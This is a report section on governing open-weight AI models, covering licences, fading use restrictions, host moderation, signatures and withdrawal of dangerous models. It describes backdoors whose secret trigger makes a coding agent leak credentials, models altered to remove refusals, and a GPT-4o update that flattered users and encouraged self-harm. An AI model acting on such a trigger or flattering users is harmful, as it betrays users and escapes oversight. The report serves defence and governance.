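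Licence terms can differ even within a model family. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters have an Apache licence, while the 3-billion-parameter model is licensed only for non-commercial use. Anyone adapting a model therefore has to check the licence for that exact model.

A developer cannot simply attach a list of banned uses to a permissive licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0 does not legally allow one, because the licence grants broad rights without conditions on use, does not require users to accept it, and already contains the full list of conditions for redistributing the files. The paper examined 500 model cards on Hugging Face and found that 17.8% of the models had custom licences with use policies, and another 3.4%, all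 Gemma models, had a separate use policy.

The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model, combine the two approaches. They publish the weights under Apache 2.0, but people must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading them from Hugging Face (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). If the argument about Apache is right, someone who gets the weights from another person's copy has the licence's broad rights without having agreed to the policy. The developers don't claim that the arrangement is legally sufficient, but every direct downloader is at least told which uses are prohibited, and there is a record that they agreed.

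### What a ban can achieve

A licence cannot stop anyone from running the files, and its terms are unlikely to deter a criminal who already risks prison for fraud.

A licence's ban on a use has more effect on companies with lawyers, customers and a reputation to protect. Careless teams can learn from it that the use is unacceptable, and it gives the developer grounds to sue and a host a reason to take down a copy. But usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce the licence, and they have to find the violator and pay for the case. Srikumar and colleagues also warn that restrictions may drive users away from the safest models to ones with freer licences.

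It is also unclear what a licence covers. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that Creative Commons wrote its licences for creative works, and that no court has decided what counts as a derivative of a model. It is arguable whether even a copy of the weights stored at lower precision counts as one.

A developer that wants to restrict use should write short, specific bans that a host can apply without guessing what they mean. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hosts keep a list of licences clear enough to act on.

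### How use restrictions fade in derivatives

People also have to know a restriction exists. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how long restrictions stay visible as people build new models from existing ones.

Researchers took a snapshot of 2,142,823 public model repositories (pages that hold a model's files and documents) on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used model cards, tags and names to trace 1,033,781 links between models and the models they came from. They then selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and followed 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

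A program checked each licence for restrictions. In a test on 200 licence texts with agreed answers, 96% of the texts it flagged contained restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the texts that contained them.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about an eighth would still show one after four steps.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied to a model. Outsiders could tell for 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at times over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The team calls the point where it drops below 20% the "governance horizon", which they put at seven steps. That figure makes the problem sound more distant than it is, because the terms were already unclear for 62% of models one step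 from the original.

Software licences lasted better than model licences in a comparison that used PyPI, a large collection of Python programs. Researchers scored how restrictive the licences were, starting at 1.00 for programs under a strict licence. The average fell to 0.42 after two steps along the chain of dependent programs, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth. Each program lists the programs it depends on in a machine-readable form, so their licences can still be traced. Altered weights contain no such record, so each new uploader has to state the terms again.

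A restriction that is no longer displayed may still be legally binding, which the study does not measure. The study covers one site on one date and excludes repositories with restricted access, so gated copies might keep their restrictions more often. However, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports a similar result. Licences written specifically for AI, such as those that ban surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. The paper advises rights holders to add contracts or gated access.

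Xu and colleagues then simulated rules that a platform could introduce. Under one rule, models without licence information inherited their parents' terms. The horizon did not move when the platform enforced this rule on fewer than half of those models, partly because many of them belong to families with no stated terms.

Another rule required every such model to have a declared licence, and treated a model as restricted if it had no licence to inherit. At 50% enforcement, the horizon moved to an average of 8.5 steps. At 75%, the average was 19.8 steps, although individual simulations ranged from eight to more than 30.

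The simulation measures only whether a model has a licence listed, not whether that licence is correct. An uploader in a hurry could pick the wrong one, and the default would label some freely licensed models as restricted. Even so, requiring a licence for every upload takes little effort, and a platform could fill in the parent model's licence terms automatically and ask the uploader to confirm them.

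### What hosting platforms can do

Anyone can report a Hugging Face repository from a menu on the repository's page, and the report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Others can then add evidence, but a public report about a very dangerous model could advertise it. Anyone who finds such a model would do better to contact Hugging Face and the developer privately first.

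When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking the uploader to make it private, gating it or disabling access. Its rules also require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload content that could help generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

| Action by a host | What it achieves | What it misses |
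|---|---|---|
| Check the model card, licence and test evidence | Finds missing information and obvious violations | What the model can do after further training |
| Label the model | Warns people who come across it by accident | Visitors can click past the warning |
| Make it less visible | Reduces casual downloads | Anyone with the link can still download it |
| Gate it | Records or limits who downloads it | Approved users can pass on copies |
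| Remove it or suspend the account | Ends downloads from that page | Copies on other pages, sites and private machines |

Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hosts could review the documentation of some models before the models go online. They concede that this would work poorly for frequent updates and could turn a neutral platform into a publisher. Hosts also could not review every model, since spending ten minutes on each repository in Xu and colleagues' snapshot would take about 357,000 hours, a year's work for more than 200 people. A host could reserve such reviews for the most capable models and altered versions of them.

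The number of variants also makes removal difficult. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched Hugging Face for models that people had deliberately modified to remove refusals. It counted 3,471 originals uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original. Other people had turned 192 models from a single account into roughly 1,800 copies. Removing the first upload leaves these copies in place under other names, in other formats and on other sites.

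The figures are approximate. 10a Labs found most of the models by keyword search and used an AI model to sort them, so it will have missed some with innocent names and misclassified others. It also counted repositories, and more than one repository may hold the same weights.

Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, which suggests that a host could achieve a lot by dealing with a few users. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face. But another is mainly a conversion service, and models without refusals make up only 6% of its more than 26,000 uploads. Banning it would remove many ordinary models, so asking such services to check what they convert would do less damage.

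Models that one site removes can reappear on another. Civitai, a site for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users uploaded some of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face told Transformer that its team is always working to identify content that breaks its guidelines, and encouraged people to report any they found.

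That approach leaves much of the searching to victims, journalists and volunteers. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nude images without users having to bypass a safeguard. These details come from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), so they are worth checking against the original research.

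Hosts could catch exact copies of files they have removed by sharing a list of those files, though a small change to a file would defeat the check. The list would need to cover platforms in several countries, because removing a model from one platform does not remove it from the others. Tse and colleagues name ModelScope, a Chinese platform, alongside Hugging Face and GitHub as the places where oversight of published models happens.

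### Checking a file's origin before its behaviour

With so many copies in circulation, a company that downloads a model may receive an altered one. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA advised companies to confirm that the file is the one the developer published before testing what the model does ("establish provenance before behavior"), according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

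A digital signature lets users check that the weights they downloaded are the ones the developer released. The developer runs the file through a function that reduces it to a short code, called a hash, which changes if even one weight changes. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Users should get the public key from somewhere other than the page with the weights, since an attacker who controlled that page could replace both.

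Testing a model's behaviour cannot establish its origin, because an altered model can behave exactly like the original on every test. Someone could train the altered model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. If the trigger were three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possible triggers, and a million test prompts, each containing one possible trigger, would cover a millionth of them.

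Researchers have shown that this kind of attack takes few resources. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding agent, the model leaked the project's credentials. Separately, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

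A signed model may still be unsafe, because the developer may have made a mistake or lost control of its key. The signature also does not cover a compressed copy, because compression changes the file. A user who wants a smaller version can compress the signed original or look for a signature from whoever made the copy. If there is no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the model's integrity as an open risk.

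Many people have shared models in a format called Pickle, which can run hidden code as soon as someone opens the file. Researchers at F5 Labs warn that a hosting platform's scans do not guarantee safety. Using a format that stores only numbers is safer, as is opening unfamiliar files on an isolated machine.

Developers can also hide an identifying mark, or fingerprint, in the weights. Unlike a signature, a fingerprint is meant to survive changes to the weights and help trace an altered copy to its source. Tse and colleagues say that people can remove fingerprints with some effort, but that they make anonymous misuse harder.

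### Watching for trouble after release

A developer cannot watch private use of its model but can look for signs of it. Srikumar and colleagues recommend following public forums and social media and giving users a clear way to report problems. Tse and colleagues add two less direct sources: altered versions of the model that people upload to public sites, and abuse of comparable hosted models, which may resemble misuse of downloaded copies. As with GPT-2, a lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody is misusing the model.

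Developers need a secure channel for incident reports and a way for staff to raise concerns without risking their jobs. A useful report would state the exact model version, where the sender got it, whether anyone had altered it, and what safeguards were running. Without these details, the developer may spend days searching its own model for a fault that an adapter introduced. Srikumar and colleagues also suggest sending anonymised cases to shared collections such as the AI Incident Database, where a pattern across several companies' models would be easier to see.

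If a report reveals a flaw, the developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version for everyone. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

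The developer has to make it easy to switch to a new version of a model. It can give the new version a distinct name, state what changed and whether existing products will still work, and put a warning on the old version's page. It should also tell the hosts, and the people who made the most widely used adaptations, about the new version.

Companies that run the model should not wait for a new version to address new threats. Microsoft and NVIDIA note that retraining and redistributing weights can lag behind those threats, and recommend protections that a company can update quickly, such as input filters, usage limits for each user, and human oversight. They also advise watching for new variants, repository changes and newly reported weaknesses.

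### When a published model proves too dangerous

Srikumar and colleagues advise developers and hosts to decide in advance when they would stop hosting a model or change its licence to limit or forbid further use. A new licence has little effect on copies already in circulation. The rights granted by Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, so people who received the model under it can keep using and sharing it. A custom licence can let the developer revoke the rights it grants, but this affects only people who respect the licence.

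A developer whose published model falls into the red zone of Tse and colleagues depends on others to limit the harm. It could combine the available measures in this order:

1. Privately warn the people who can reduce the harm, such as the maintainers of vulnerable software, and the authorities where the law requires it.
2. Agree with the main hosts on a time to remove the original and the copies they know about.
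3. Tell application builders which versions are affected and what they can use instead.
4. Explain the withdrawal publicly, without details that would help an attacker.
5. Treat the model as available to attackers when assessing the next release.

Removing a model from the main hosting sites is worthwhile even though copies survive. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used models without refusals, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. People created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began as such models became easier to install, before the largest rise in the number of models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many people use whatever is easiest to get, so removal would probably deter many of them.

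Hosts should remove a dangerous model before the developer explains why, because announcing the danger gives people a reason to download the model while they can.
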